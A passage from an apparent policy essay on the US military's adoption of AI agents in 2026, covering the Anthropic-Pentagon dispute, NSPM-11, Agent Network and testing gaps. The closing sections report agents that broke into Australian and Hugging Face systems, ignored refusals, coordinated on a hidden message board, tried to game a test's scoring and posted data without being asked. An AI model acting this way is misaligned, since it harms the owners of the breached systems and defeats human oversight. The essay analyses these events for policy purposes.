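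The model fits military agents poorly in one important respect. It assumes that only the winner's precautions matter and that the winner's disaster hurts everyone, so a team that loses the race gains nothing from having been careful. But a breach of an American network mainly hurts the United States, and American access limits protect American data whatever China does. The United States therefore has a stronger selfish reason to keep those limits than a team in the model has to take precautions. The race also has no single end, since militaries replace and update their software for decades.

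Nicholas Emery-Xu, Andrew Park and Robert Trager later found, in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, that information about rivals can reduce risk as well as increase it. In the earlier formula, a leader who learns that its lead is large can take full precautions without losing the race. In *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021), Paul Scharre, a defense analyst and former Army Ranger, argues that military spending on AI is too low to qualify as an arms race. He still worries that militaries afraid of falling behind will shorten their testing and field unsafe systems, which is the mechanism that the 2013 model describes.

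Richard Danzig, a former Navy secretary, reached a similar conclusion without a formal model. In *Technology Roulette* (2018), written for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, he accepted that the US military should seek technological superiority but denied that superiority would make the country secure. Nuclear weapons, aviation and digital networks had produced accidents and unexpected effects, and he expected the same of AI. He doubted that keeping a person in charge of decisions would be enough, because that person depends on information from the same machines. He also pointed out that rivals copy new technologies and have accidents of their own, so moving faster may leave the US facing more dangerous systems elsewhere. He recommended planning for such accidents with opponents as well as allies.

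Danzig's argument is strongest for failures that spread across borders. It is less useful for deciding whether a particular office should spend three weeks on access limits. But he points out that American haste may lead other countries to hurry too, a risk missing from the memorandum's comparison.

### Whether China waits

China's military, the People's Liberation Army (PLA), is buying AI. Carroll writes that China's policy of drawing civilian industry into defense work is "dramatically expanding" the pool of non-state companies that supply the PLA. In *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (2025), Cole McFaul, Sam Bresnick and Daniel Chou examined more than 2,800 notices of AI-related contracts that the PLA awarded in 2023 and 2024. More than 1,500 organizations won contracts, including many young private companies. Reuters reported in October 2025 that it had found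 a dozen PLA tenders from that year mentioning the Chinese AI company DeepSeek. Reuters could not confirm that all the systems it described had been built.

This is good evidence of demand, but it does not show how long the PLA takes to approve a system for a classified network, which checks it skips, or how well its units use what they buy. No comparable public figure seems to exist for Chinese accreditation, so nobody can say whether a 12-month American approval leaves the United States behind. If the PLA takes nine months, the relative delay is three months rather than twelve, and if it takes longer than a year, the United States is ahead.

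The PLA appears to have trouble too. For *China's Military AI Roadblocks* (2024), Bresnick studied articles by Chinese defense experts, who worried about poor data, weak testing and whether commanders could trust AI systems. These experts saw the same kinds of obstacles as the Americans did, though they were writing before the recent generation of language models, and the problems may have eased since.

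The Chinese government has also restricted AI agents in its own offices. In March 2026, Bloomberg reported that government agencies and state-owned companies, including the largest banks, had received warnings not to install OpenClaw on office computers. OpenClaw is an open-source agent that can read files, send messages and operate other programs on a user's machine. The stated concern was security. Some staff who had already installed it had to tell their employers, who would check the machine and perhaps remove the software. Around the same time, some local governments were offering subsidies to companies that built products with OpenClaw.

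China therefore promoted agents in the economy while keeping at least one of them off government computers. This only somewhat weakens the claim that China does not wait, because the warnings concerned civilian offices and one piece of foreign-made software. The PLA could be using other agents with few restrictions on networks that outsiders cannot see. Still, the episode shows that Beijing considers an agent with its user's full access a security problem, and it would be odd for Washington to set aside the same concern in order to compete with China.

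### When a breach helps the rival

A breach can help an adversary more directly than delay does, but the memorandum weighs delay against error as though only delay helped. In 2016 Su Bin, a Chinese businessman, pleaded guilty in a US court to conspiring with hackers in China to steal data about the C-17 transport plane and American fighter jets from defense contractors. A year earlier, the US government disclosed that background-check records on about 21.5 million people had been stolen, a theft American officials linked to China. Neither theft involved an AI agent, but both show what an adversary can gain when one intrusion opens a large store of files. An agent with wide access to pooled data creates the same opportunity.

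This changes the numbers in the fictional example. Suppose a breach does 300 units of damage to the United States and also gives China information worth 150 units to it. The United States is then 450 units worse off relative to China. The three weeks of controls now save 67.5 units, while the delay still loses about 7. If China would spend the same three weeks waiting for its own approvals, the United States would lose almost nothing relative to China by waiting.

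Delay also does no further harm once the agent arrives, whereas an intruder who steals plans keeps them. An undetected intruder can keep reading, which is why the Army's reviewers worried so much about the lack of logs in the 2025 command prototype.

Anyone who cites competition with China in making a decision has to count what China might gain from an error. A breach might not benefit China, because the intruder may be a criminal or the lost files may be trivial. Reports of agents exceeding their access in the summer of 2026 also involve failures without any foreign intruder.

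### The best case for speed

The strongest evidence that slow approval can kill people comes from a former intelligence officer quoted by Carroll, who believed that software "was the reason that a bunch of civilians had died" because fixes for known faults were still awaiting an ATO. This is one person's belief, and Carroll does not identify the incident or the software. But the logic is hard to fault, because the faulty system was already in use and holding back the fix protected nobody.

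Slow approval can also make networks less secure. An Amazon Web Services employee told Carroll that the long process delayed more secure designs for the company's classified cloud regions. Program managers with a security patch that might count as a significant change can either install it and risk a reprimand or leave a known vulnerability open for months. For fixes like these, the memorandum is right, and its argument holds regardless of competition with China. A patch that doesn't change an agent's data access or tools can go through quickly without loosening the limits on the agent.

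Supporters of speed can also argue that the checks don't work. Assessors have asked cloud companies for documents about physical hardware that made no sense for a cloud system, and they understand AI models even less well. If a review of an agent's access limits is that poor, it might cut the chance of a breach only from 20% to 18%. In the example, the review would then prevent 6 units of loss but cause 7, and the command would be right to skip it. This is a better reason to replace the review than to drop the access limits, which can stop an agent from opening a file even if the assessor never understood the model.

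The argument is strongest in wartime. If a battle made the planning agent worth more than about 65 units a month, three weeks without it would lose more than the 45 units that the controls save. Hegseth told officials to weigh risks "as if we were at war", which means valuing every month at something like that rate, even in peacetime. A real war would also make a breach more harmful, because an enemy who read the plan could act on it the same day. If war multiplied both the agent's value and the harm from a breach by ten, the three-week delay would lose about 69 units and the controls would save 450.

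## February to June 2026: more models and agents on classified networks

### The demand for "all lawful uses"

In early 2026 the Department tried to remove one safeguard outright, Anthropic's limits on how the military may use its AI model Claude. Anthropic barred the Department from using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. The fullest public account of the dispute is the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), which Judge Rita Lin issued on August 27. The two sides did not contest most of its facts.

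Defense and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. From March 2025 the Department used Claude Gov, a version for national security work. Its terms allowed foreign intelligence analysis, offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection. The two bans existed only in the contract. Anthropic could not directly see how the Department used the model and had no technical means of stopping a forbidden use. Claude Gov had a monitor that scored prompts for risk, but Anthropic could not read the scores and the monitor could not block anything.

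The Department had approved Anthropic with these limits in place. The Department's security agency granted the company a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 its AI office signed an agreement with the company worth up to $200 million. Officials evidently did not consider the limits a security problem at the time.

In the fall of 2025 the Department and Anthropic began to discuss putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the Department's platform for commercial AI models. The Department told Anthropic to drop every restriction and accept "all lawful uses." It made this demand before Hegseth's January strategy required similar wording in all contracts for AI services. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two bans.

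Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, exchanged emails and draft clauses with Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, from December to early March. Amodei argued that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably, and that a mistake could have grave consequences. On surveillance, Anthropic believed that existing law did not account for what AI makes possible, and that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended.

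The surveillance argument resembles the port planner's problem because both the law and officials' limited time used to restrain surveillance. A contract that permits every lawful use keeps the legal limit but does not replace the limit that officials' time imposed.

Hegseth's main concern was control. When he met Amodei on February 24, he praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns "understandable," but said that other vendors had never raised them and would never hold a veto over the Department. According to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*, Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell said that month that the Department had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, or in autonomous weapons without human involvement. If that was true, the two bans ruled out nothing the Department planned to do,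 and the dispute was mostly about who would have the final say if those plans changed.

The Department had a good argument on that point. Voters can hold a government, but not a company, accountable for how the military fights, and a commander can't plan an operation around software whose maker might object partway through it. But the Department could have bought another model, and Amodei repeatedly offered to help it switch.

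### The designation and two court rulings

Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5:00 p.m. on February 27 to agree. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, a label that keeps a company's products out of defense contracts for fear of spying or sabotage. He also threatened to use the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel a company to supply what national defense requires. Lin later pointed out that Hegseth was threatening to treat Anthropic both as a danger to national security and as essential to it.

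Amodei refused publicly on February 26. At 3:47 p.m. the next day, before the deadline, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth then barred defense contractors from doing any business with the company, even work unrelated to the military.

The ban had large exceptions from the start. Trump allowed a six-month phase-out, during which the Department told other contractors not to use Claude but required Anthropic to keep supplying it. The military relied heavily on the model in that period. In Operation Epic Fury, the 2026 campaign against Iran, Central Command used Claude to generate and prioritize roughly 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, according to Kane and Chaudhry. It did so through the Maven Smart System, Palantir's software for managing battles and targets.

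The Department had relied on two laws for its designations, as Anthropic (2026) explained in a court brief. The company challenged one designation before Lin in San Francisco and the other, made under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, in the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington.

Lin ruled for Anthropic on nearly all its claims. The government's entire rationale was a four-page memorandum written after two of the three actions it was meant to justify. Officials had first argued that Anthropic kept secret access to its model after delivery, but they backed away from this and conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. Their remaining argument was that they distrusted the company because of its criticism in the press. Lin found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its speech, denied it a chance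 to respond beforehand, and exceeded the statute. She added that the Department was free to choose another vendor.

The D.C. Circuit, however, refused on April 8 to suspend the other designation while the case continued (*Order*, 2026). The judges weighed a limited financial loss for one company against judicial interference in how the military obtains AI during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. On September 25, the court upheld the designation by two votes to one.

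The majority held that the 2018 law requires only a reasonable finding of risk and that the supplier need not intend harm. Two facts persuaded the judges, according to the law firm Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026): Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency, and Anthropic had asserted that a possible military operation would violate its terms. The Department feared that soldiers could die if the model refused to cooperate in combat. The court also gave weight to Anthropic's role in training the model and its theoretical ability to send updates, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026).

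The refusals are weak evidence about military use. They seem to come from the incident Lin described at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude. Anthropic worked with the government to fix the problem, and Lin's record contained no sign that the agency was unhappy with the result. The possible conflict over an operation is better evidence, because a supplier that interprets its own terms could object at a bad moment. Judge Karen Henderson dissented and, in Steptoe's account, thought that the 2018 law also required malicious intent.

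The two rulings can both stand because they concern different laws, and one valid designation is enough to keep Anthropic out of the Department's contracts. On October 13, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. Seventeen former national security officials, including Avril Haines and Susan Rice, supported the request. They called the designation a pretext and warned that the ruling threatened every defense contractor, according to Vincent (2026), in *Former U.S. officials urge D.C. Circuit to reconsider decision in Anthropic-Pentagon fight*. On November 18, the government opposed a rehearing, according to Foretek (2026), in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*. The court had not decided by November 20. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thought a rehearing likely because the court had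 reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018.

Removing the two bans changes little inside a classified network, because Anthropic could never enforce them there. Neither ban limited which files an agent could open. The larger effect is probably on other suppliers, who now know what a refusal can lead to. There is little sign that competition with China drove the dispute, since officials gave control, trust and reliability in combat as their reasons.

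### Eight suppliers, and millions of users

Kane and Chaudhry report that on May 1 the Department increased the number of leading AI companies authorized on its highest-classification networks from one to eight, including OpenAI and Google. The agreements cover Impact Levels 6 and 7, the Department's labels for the cloud environments that hold its classified and most sensitive information.

OpenAI had announced a classified agreement within a day of Trump's ban. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said that the agreement prohibited domestic mass surveillance and kept humans responsible for the use of force, including by autonomous weapons. He added that existing law and Department policy already reflected both principles. If the agreement only restates existing policy, it protects less than Anthropic's flat ban would have, because the Department can change its own policy. The Department's directive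 on autonomous weapons calls for appropriate human judgment over the use of force but does not require a person to approve every strike.

With eight suppliers, the Department depends less on any one of them. If one model fails, refuses a request or turns out to have a security flaw, a unit can switch to another. But a supplier that insists on limits also has less bargaining power, as Hegseth made clear to Amodei.

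More suppliers also require more testing. If each of the eight provides one model and updates it every three months, the Department receives 32 new versions a year, or about one every 11 days. Kane and Chaudhry say the Department did not add evaluation facilities, staff or legal capacity to match the additional suppliers.

GenAI.mil has grown more slowly, and the models the Department has announced for it handle unclassified work. It opened to more than 3 million service members, civilian employees and contractors in December 2025, with Google's Gemini. Officials said at the time that Claude, ChatGPT and Grok would follow, but the dispute kept Claude off. ChatGPT and Grok arrived only on August 31, 2026, nearly nine months after the launch (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*). An official nonetheless told Vincent that the Department was "moving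 at wartime speed" to stay ahead of its adversaries.

All three products have clearance for Impact Level 5, which covers sensitive but unclassified information. The military version of ChatGPT lets staff upload files, group them into projects and build custom GPTs. These are assistants for repeated tasks, such as filling in travel forms. Most of these tasks are harmless, but somebody in each office now decides what instructions and files an assistant gets. A security review of the platform covers the shared software, but would not normally cover each assistant that an employee later builds on it.

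Defense One's *Agentic-AI tools aim to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’* cites a Department official working on intelligence security who was enthusiastic about letting people build their own agents. The official also said that keeping track of how every agent performs is a major challenge. According to the article's summary, governing all the agents will be nearly impossible. This is one anonymous official's opinion, but the difficulty is easy to understand, because an office can limit an agent's access only if it knows that the agent exists, what it is for and who is responsible for it.

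### National Security Presidential Memorandum 11

On June 5 Trump replaced Biden's 2024 memorandum on AI in national security with the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). He ordered agencies to make the most advanced models widely available "without delay" and to eliminate "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment." He blamed earlier administrations for "undue bureaucracy" and said that competitors had meanwhile deployed military AI with little regard for human oversight or civil liberties. The public text does not name China. A classified annex was due within 90 days.

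| Subject | What Trump ordered | Who is responsible | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | Update purchasing so that the newest models from several suppliers arrive rapidly | The Secretary of War, the Director of National Intelligence and heads of agencies with intelligence offices | 120 days |
| Sharing | Start joint exchanges of AI data and models that users can reach from several separate networks | The Director of National Intelligence, the Secretaries of War and Energy, and the NSA director | 120 days |
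| Security | Write a joint strategy on AI risk and guidance that sets baseline security practices | The Director of National Intelligence, the Secretary of War and the NSA director | 120 days |
| Testing | Submit standard methods for testing and evaluating AI | The Secretary of War, through the NSA director, and the Director of National Intelligence | 120 days |
| Governance | Issue a policy for AI on national security systems | The Committee on National Security Systems and the OMB director | 90 days |
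| Autonomous weapons | Update the Department's directive | The Secretary of War | 90 days |
| Suppliers | End contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies | The Secretary of War, the Director of National Intelligence and other agency heads | None |

The 90-day period ended on September 3 and the 120-day period on October 3. Trump set no deadline for deploying a new model. The one-month deployment deadline that Kane and Chaudhry attribute to him comes from Hegseth's January strategy. The only 30-day limit in the June memorandum is for telling the White House about a contract waiver.

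The biggest loss of formal safeguards came near the end of the section on policies, where Trump rescinded Biden's memorandum "and associated guidance," which presumably includes the companion framework with its nine prohibited uses and minimum practices. The replacement policy was due three months later, so for at least that long, no presidential rule specifically required agencies to test high-impact national security systems in realistic conditions. Acts of Congress, the Constitution and the Department's own directives still applied.

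Trump told the officials writing the new policy to keep it consistent, where appropriate, with the rules for ordinary government systems. Those rules require testing before deployment for high-impact uses, so the new policy could restore much of what he rescinded. But because of the words "where appropriate", the officials could also leave those requirements out.

The memorandum's one short provision on sharing covers the joint exchanges, which would let agencies use data and models across separate networks for shared tasks. Agencies could avoid each preparing the same data, and models trained on better data might make fewer mistakes. But separate networks limit how far an intruder or a misdirected agent can get, and the exchanges would connect some of them. Trump did not say who could use the exchanges or how agencies would apply need to know there. The public text doesn't mention AI agents.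 It defines "AI incident response," including recovery from data leaks, but no provision uses the term, which may be left over from a draft or intended for the annex.

Trump also required that no company or adversary be able to block, disable or degrade an AI system that the military depends on, or make material changes to it without the government's knowledge and approval. This partly improves the security of agents, because testers examine one version of a model and their results no longer apply if the supplier silently replaces it. But a supplier that discovers its model behaving dangerously can't switch it off itself. The Department has to notice the problem and act, which requires good logs and people to read them.

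Agencies must end contracts with companies whose conduct repeatedly conflicts with these policies, as far as the law allows. Kane and Chaudhry read this as a duty to drop any company that limits the military's use of its technology, but the text is less clear. A supplier that bans certain uses but can't technically enforce the ban, such as Anthropic, may not have the "capability to prevent use". However, a government lawyer might count the supplier's ability to sue or end the contract as such a capability. Agency heads can use a waiver to keep a company for up to a year, for example for urgent operations or testing. Officials may therefore need a waiver under Trump's memorandum to keep a supplier that insists on its own safeguards, whereas Biden's framework required one to skip a safeguard.

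Experts disagree about how much the memorandum changed. In *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right*, Vinh Nguyen, formerly the NSA's chief responsible AI officer, sees an attempt to require both speed and safeguards, with testing inside government and assurance written into contracts. In the same piece, Michael Horowitz, who held a senior Pentagon post on emerging capabilities, finds "more continuity than change" from Biden's policy but doubts that people will trust the Trump White House to carry out the new one. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil-liberties group, says in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) that the memorandum pays only "lip service" to constitutional rights and privacy.

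Horowitz is right about the broad principles, since Trump also demands reliable systems, testing and accountable commanders. But Biden's framework told agencies what to do when a system failed a test, while Trump left such details to documents that did not yet exist. Nguyen similarly points out that the memorandum forbids unlawful surveillance but leaves open whether a company, the president, the courts or Congress should decide what counts as unlawful.

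### Agent Network

On June 25 the Department announced Agent Network, one of the seven pace-setting projects that Hegseth listed in January. The Department of War's *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting* describes agents that "continuously scan defense intelligence and operational systems" and turn what they find into options for commanders within seconds. The Department's AI office leads the project with the military commands for the Pacific, Europe and Latin America. The technology comes from Palantir and Lumbra, a smaller company whose software coordinates AI agents.

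MeriTalk reports that the first uses are decision-making and predictive targeting. The wider aim is a common network of agents, so that units don't each have to build their own. That could improve security, because a central office can set access rules once and see which agents are running. But a flaw in those rules would also have a much wider effect.

The Department says that Agent Network "does not autonomously select or strike targets" and that commanders remain in charge of every decision. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes a similar decision in Palantir's existing Maven software. A user can pick a target that the AI has detected, compare nearby aircraft or weapons by distance, fuel and time to strike, and order an attack. With Agent Network, a person would still make the final choice, but agents would first decide which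 developments matter and which options to show. A commander cannot easily reject an option because of an omission she doesn't know about.

Time also limits human approval. At the start of the Iran campaign, the pace was a thousand targets in 24 hours, or one every 86 seconds. Central Command had many people reviewing targets, so each one probably got longer than that. But agents that produce options within seconds will increase the number of options far more easily than the military can add reviewers. Kane and Chaudhry compare this with 2003, when American Patriot missile batteries in a largely automatic mode shot down two friendly aircraft over Iraq and killed three aircrew. The batteries' operators had learned to trust the system and had no good way to question it.

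The agents' data permissions do not seem to be public. The Department does not say whether an agent has its own identity, which systems it can read, or whether its logs record what it opens. It promises only "rigorous testing, operational evaluation and oversight" during development and fielding.

These questions are harder to answer for Agent Network than for the port planner's agent. Her agent searched because she asked it to, so the document store could check her account. An agent that scans all day starts work before anyone asks a question. If it runs under a commander's account, it inherits some of the widest access in the organization. If it has its own account, somebody has to decide what it may read before knowing what it will find, and an official under pressure to produce results will be inclined to let it read everything.

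Its answers can also reveal information to people who have no need to know it. For example, an agent might combine a report from a secret source with a ship's fuel records and recommend an option to three staff officers, one of whom has no need to know about the source. Checking which files the agent may open does not prevent this. The network also has to check whether each reader may see every source behind the answer, or hide the parts that a reader may not see. If it does this well, an agent could use more data than any one officer is allowed to read without revealing the restricted parts. The Department has not said whether Agent Network works this way.

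Some doubts concern the technology itself. Vishal Sikka, a former chief executive of the software company SAP, argued in 2025 that a language model performs only a fixed amount of computation for each word or part of a word it produces, so it will give false answers to sufficiently complex problems. His argument applies best to a model working alone, since an agent can pass a calculation to an ordinary program. Illia Pashkov, who runs an AI company, told Defense One that he had seen agents compress weeks of analysts' work into an afternoon. He was more worried about a confident agent "without a leash, a logbook, or a human who owns the call," and mentioned a company whose agent had wiped a live database.

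### Testing did not keep up

Jordan Kane and Hamza Chaudhry give the best-argued criticism of this period. They consider it necessary to remove the old barriers but say the Department did not then build the capacity to test what it was adopting. Chaudhry works for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the risks of AI, but he and Kane are right in their main point that a faster security approval does not show whether a system does what its supplier claims.

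Kane and Chaudhry's strongest example is Maven. In an Army evaluation, it identified objects correctly 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts. Those figures date from 2024 and the system has changed since, so they are poor evidence of how accurate it was over Iran. Kane and Chaudhry complain that no newer public figure exists, even though the campaign reached 13,000 strikes in 38 days. They say the Department relies largely on benchmarks provided by vendors and has no independent way to tell whether Maven has caught up with human analysts.

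They somewhat overstate their case against the June memorandum when they write that Trump did not identify which office would be responsible for assurance. He named no single office, but he assigned the security strategy and the testing methods to particular officials, with deadlines. Their criticism about funding is better supported, because the memorandum provides no new money and the planned AI test range depends on appropriations from Congress.

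Kane and Chaudhry also wrote in August that the Department had missed the July deadline for first demonstrations of the pace-setting projects and had made no statement about the projects' status. The second claim is wrong for at least one project, since the Department announced Agent Network on June 25. The Department probably did miss the deadline, because the announcement describes what the agents will do and names the companies but mentions no demonstration, users or test results. However, the Department could have held demonstrations on classified networks without telling the public.

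A project that goes into use without careful testing is a greater security concern than a late demonstration, which may be late because the project is being tested more carefully. Kane and Chaudhry want independent centers at universities and federally funded laboratories to compare AI targeting with human analysts on classified data. The centers would also try to trick each new version of a model with hidden instructions and measure how carefully operators check its recommendations under time pressure. Tests with hidden instructions are especially relevant to Agent Network, whose agents read material from many sources around the clock. Even a model that passes will sometimes fail in use, and the damage will depend on what the agent is allowed to access.

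## Summer 2026: agents that went beyond their authorized access

Between July and September 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had repeatedly gone beyond the access it allowed them. OpenAI is one of the eight companies the Department authorized on its most sensitive networks in May 2026. The agents were running in OpenAI's own training and tests, with some protections turned off. No publicly known case has occurred on a classified network, but the incidents are good evidence of what an agent may do when its task needs something it isn't allowed to have.

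### The Medicare statistics portal

In June OpenAI was training an experimental model that it did not plan to release. One task was to find how much the government spent per person on medicines for skin conditions in communities in Victoria, Australia. According to the company's statement, much of which appears in IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026), the model was supposed to use published statistics. When it had trouble finding the figure, it gained access to the non-public part of a website where Services Australia, the government's benefits agency, publishes statistics on the Medicare health insurance program. It ran commands there, retrieved internal files and credentials, and wrote its own files.

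OpenAI found no evidence that the model reached anyone's medical records, and the government said the portal held only aggregated data. The government also said the system was not compromised, according to TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'*. That claim is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's list of what the model did. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese's narrower claim that there was no sign of a "broader compromise to the network" fits the facts better.

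The portal refused the agent at first. Jose and Thomas (2026), in *Albanese calls OpenAI agent’s Medicare breach ‘unacceptable’*, quote Albanese as saying that the agent "didn't accept no for an answer." The model lacked the full safeguards of OpenAI's public products. OpenAI says its current monitoring would have caught the activity and alerted staff.

The agent got in on June 18, but OpenAI didn't find out until August 11, 54 days later, while reviewing old activity. OpenAI then took another 30 days to tell Services Australia, by writing to a public mailbox for reports of security flaws. The Australian government had not detected the breach in those 84 days. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) later reported on emails and texts that revealed delays in Canberra too. OpenAI apologized in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), and on October 6 it conceded that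 it had botched its response, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI sorry for Australia hack, wants to rebuild trust* (2026).

OpenAI's review also found activity at three other Australian agencies. At the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, the agents tried and failed to get around access controls, and the material they obtained appears to have been public. The crime statistics bureau in New South Wales had a public mapping tool that supplied credentials to any browser, and its system returned configuration data and logs. In Victoria, agents found an exposed access key and used it to query the health department's reporting system. OpenAI could not tell whether the department had meant that information to be accessible, and an agent on any network has the same difficulty because a permission granted by mistake works just like an intended one.

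### Hugging Face

In July, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. This happened during a test called ExploitGym, which measures how well a model can find and use flaws in software. Each agent was allowed to attack a practice target inside a sandbox, but was not supposed to reach the internet or communicate with agents working on other tasks. It could, however, use a shared server that supplied software packages.

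Both restrictions failed at that server. OpenAI had given many of its research runs the same login, and in May agents began using it to leave one another notes. According to OpenAI's technical report, the login's ordinary permissions allowed this. OpenAI had also cut the agents off from the internet, but the server was still connected so that it could download packages. By May 26, agents were exploiting a flaw to send their own requests through it.

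In July the agents found login credentials that Hugging Face users had exposed online. Between July 11 and 13 they ran commands on 41 of the company's production workers, which process datasets for its users. They downloaded four private code repositories and collected credentials for cloud accounts and the company's messaging system. Agents running an unreleased model did most of this, but agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, a model OpenAI sells, also took part and copied some private data into a public dataset.

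The AI safety research groups METR and Redwood Research investigated the agents' behavior. Greenblatt (2026) reports in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 agents in separate sandboxes used the message board. The agents found a way to cheat on the test within four hours, then spent days trying to make the scoring software accept it.

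Several safeguards were missing. OpenAI had switched off the classifiers that block dangerous cyber requests because it wanted to measure everything the models could do. The agents also ran without the standing instructions and second-model review of risky actions that OpenAI provides for customers. OpenAI used monitors to check models' written reasoning in much of its other work, but not in these tests. In *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI estimates that its current monitors would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach. That estimate is plausible but slightly favorable to OpenAI, since the company had by then used hindsight to improve its monitoring.

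One more alert would probably not have been enough either. In late May, an internal team saw agents using the message board and the internet. On June 27, a security tool flagged suspicious activity. The staff on call traced it to the test but advised that there was no need to stop. After a second alert on July 5, OpenAI took the server offline and removed the shared login from new runs. But the leaders handling the response did not know about the message board or grasp its importance. The tests resumed on July 7, and agents were back on the internet the next day. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these as signs that the company missed or failed to act on.

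Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself and disclosed it on July 16. The next day OpenAI asked Hugging Face, as a customer, whether its own data was affected. OpenAI found evidence that its agents were responsible on July 20, after an alert about its internal systems. This was nine days after the agents first ran commands on Hugging Face's machines and 55 days after they first reached the internet. State attorneys general emphasized this order of events in their *MultiState Letter to OpenAI re Hugging Face* (2026).

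Outsiders have checked only part of this account. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked METR and Redwood to examine only July 7 to 13. Three investigators worked at the company over six days. In the text that beSpacific (2026) reposted, they wrote that, apart from the removals they noted, OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions. The public therefore depends mostly on OpenAI for information about May and June, when stopping the agents would have been easiest. In a follow-up letter to OpenAI, Representative Greg Casar complained that the company had neither confirmed nor denied reports that monitoring systems were disconnected during earlier tests.

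### Tasks an agent cannot finish

The Medicare and Hugging Face incidents both happened because agents could not finish a task with the access they had, which matters for least privilege. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had solved before the incident. These make up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board.

Narrow permissions will produce more tasks of this kind. If the port planner's agent needs a harbor survey in a folder it cannot open, its designer would want it to report the gap and ask for access. OpenAI's agents often looked for another way in. This complicates the case for tight limits, but it doesn't justify wide access, which would give the agent everything it might have tried to take. A program with tight limits therefore needs a quick way for an agent to request more access, and limits that still work when the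 agent tries to get around them. OpenAI says it now rewards its models in training for stopping safely or asking for clarification when they cannot complete a task.

The agents also treated one another's messages as permission. One agent paused after noting in its reasoning that running code on Hugging Face's systems was unauthorized. It went ahead when another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. Some agents declined to take part, and a few tried to stop the transfer of private data. Behavior varied between copies of similar models with similar tasks, which makes it hard to predict from a few tests.

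### US government websites

On September 25, OpenAI disclosed that it was reviewing several incidents from the summer in which its agents had searched US federal websites. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed U.S. government sites* (2026), an Associated Press report published by the Los Angeles Times, gives the fullest account. At the Department of Education, agents found developer keys, which give software access to government data, but they gathered only public information. At the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), they collected public information and posted it elsewhere on the internet without being asked to. The SEC said the agents had not accessed any non-public information, and the Department of Education found no effect on its website or databases.

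Some details are unsettled. Transluce, an organization that evaluates AI systems, says that agents apparently from OpenAI also tried and failed to hack an Education Department website, but OpenAI has not confirmed this. In *OpenAI спря обучението на нови модели след серия от инциденти*, the Bulgarian news site Actualno, citing the German newspaper *Bild*, says the exposed credentials were at the Census Bureau instead. The report dates the incidents only to the summer, so they could have taken anywhere from days to months to discover.

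These were the mildest of the incidents, but the SEC case involves a different safeguard from the others. The agents were allowed to read everything they read, so no access limit failed. The missing safeguard was a check on what they did with the material afterwards, such as a person's approval before posting. The equivalent on a defense network would be an agent that copies a report it is allowed to read into a folder that unauthorized people can open.

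Within hours of the disclosure, OpenAI paused training of its latest models until it was confident it had additional safeguards. President Trump rejected any wider slowdown, citing competition with China. He said the United States would not be "putting on brakes" and that people wanted to stop its progress because it was "leading China by a lot." He was responding to calls to slow AI development in general, which would take far more time than adding separate logins or better logs for agents.

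### Tests by the UK's AI Security Institute

Incidents alone cannot show how often agents overstep, because nobody publishes the number of uneventful runs. But in July the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, recorded 19 unsanctioned actions across 122 runs of its cybersecurity tests. One run can contain several such actions, so at most about 16% of the runs had any.

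The agents were attacking simulated networks. According to OpenAI's post on outside evaluations, the institute had left internet access on so that the agents could find their own tools, as a real attacker would, and OpenAI's cyber classifiers were off. Agents running GPT-5.6 Sol took two actions that involved real external accounts and services, neither necessary for the task, according to the *Oversight letter to OpenAI* from Rep. Casar's office. An agent with open internet access and instructions to attack is about as likely to overstep as any agent could be, so the July figure is a poor estimate of how likely an agent that summarizes supply reports is to do so.

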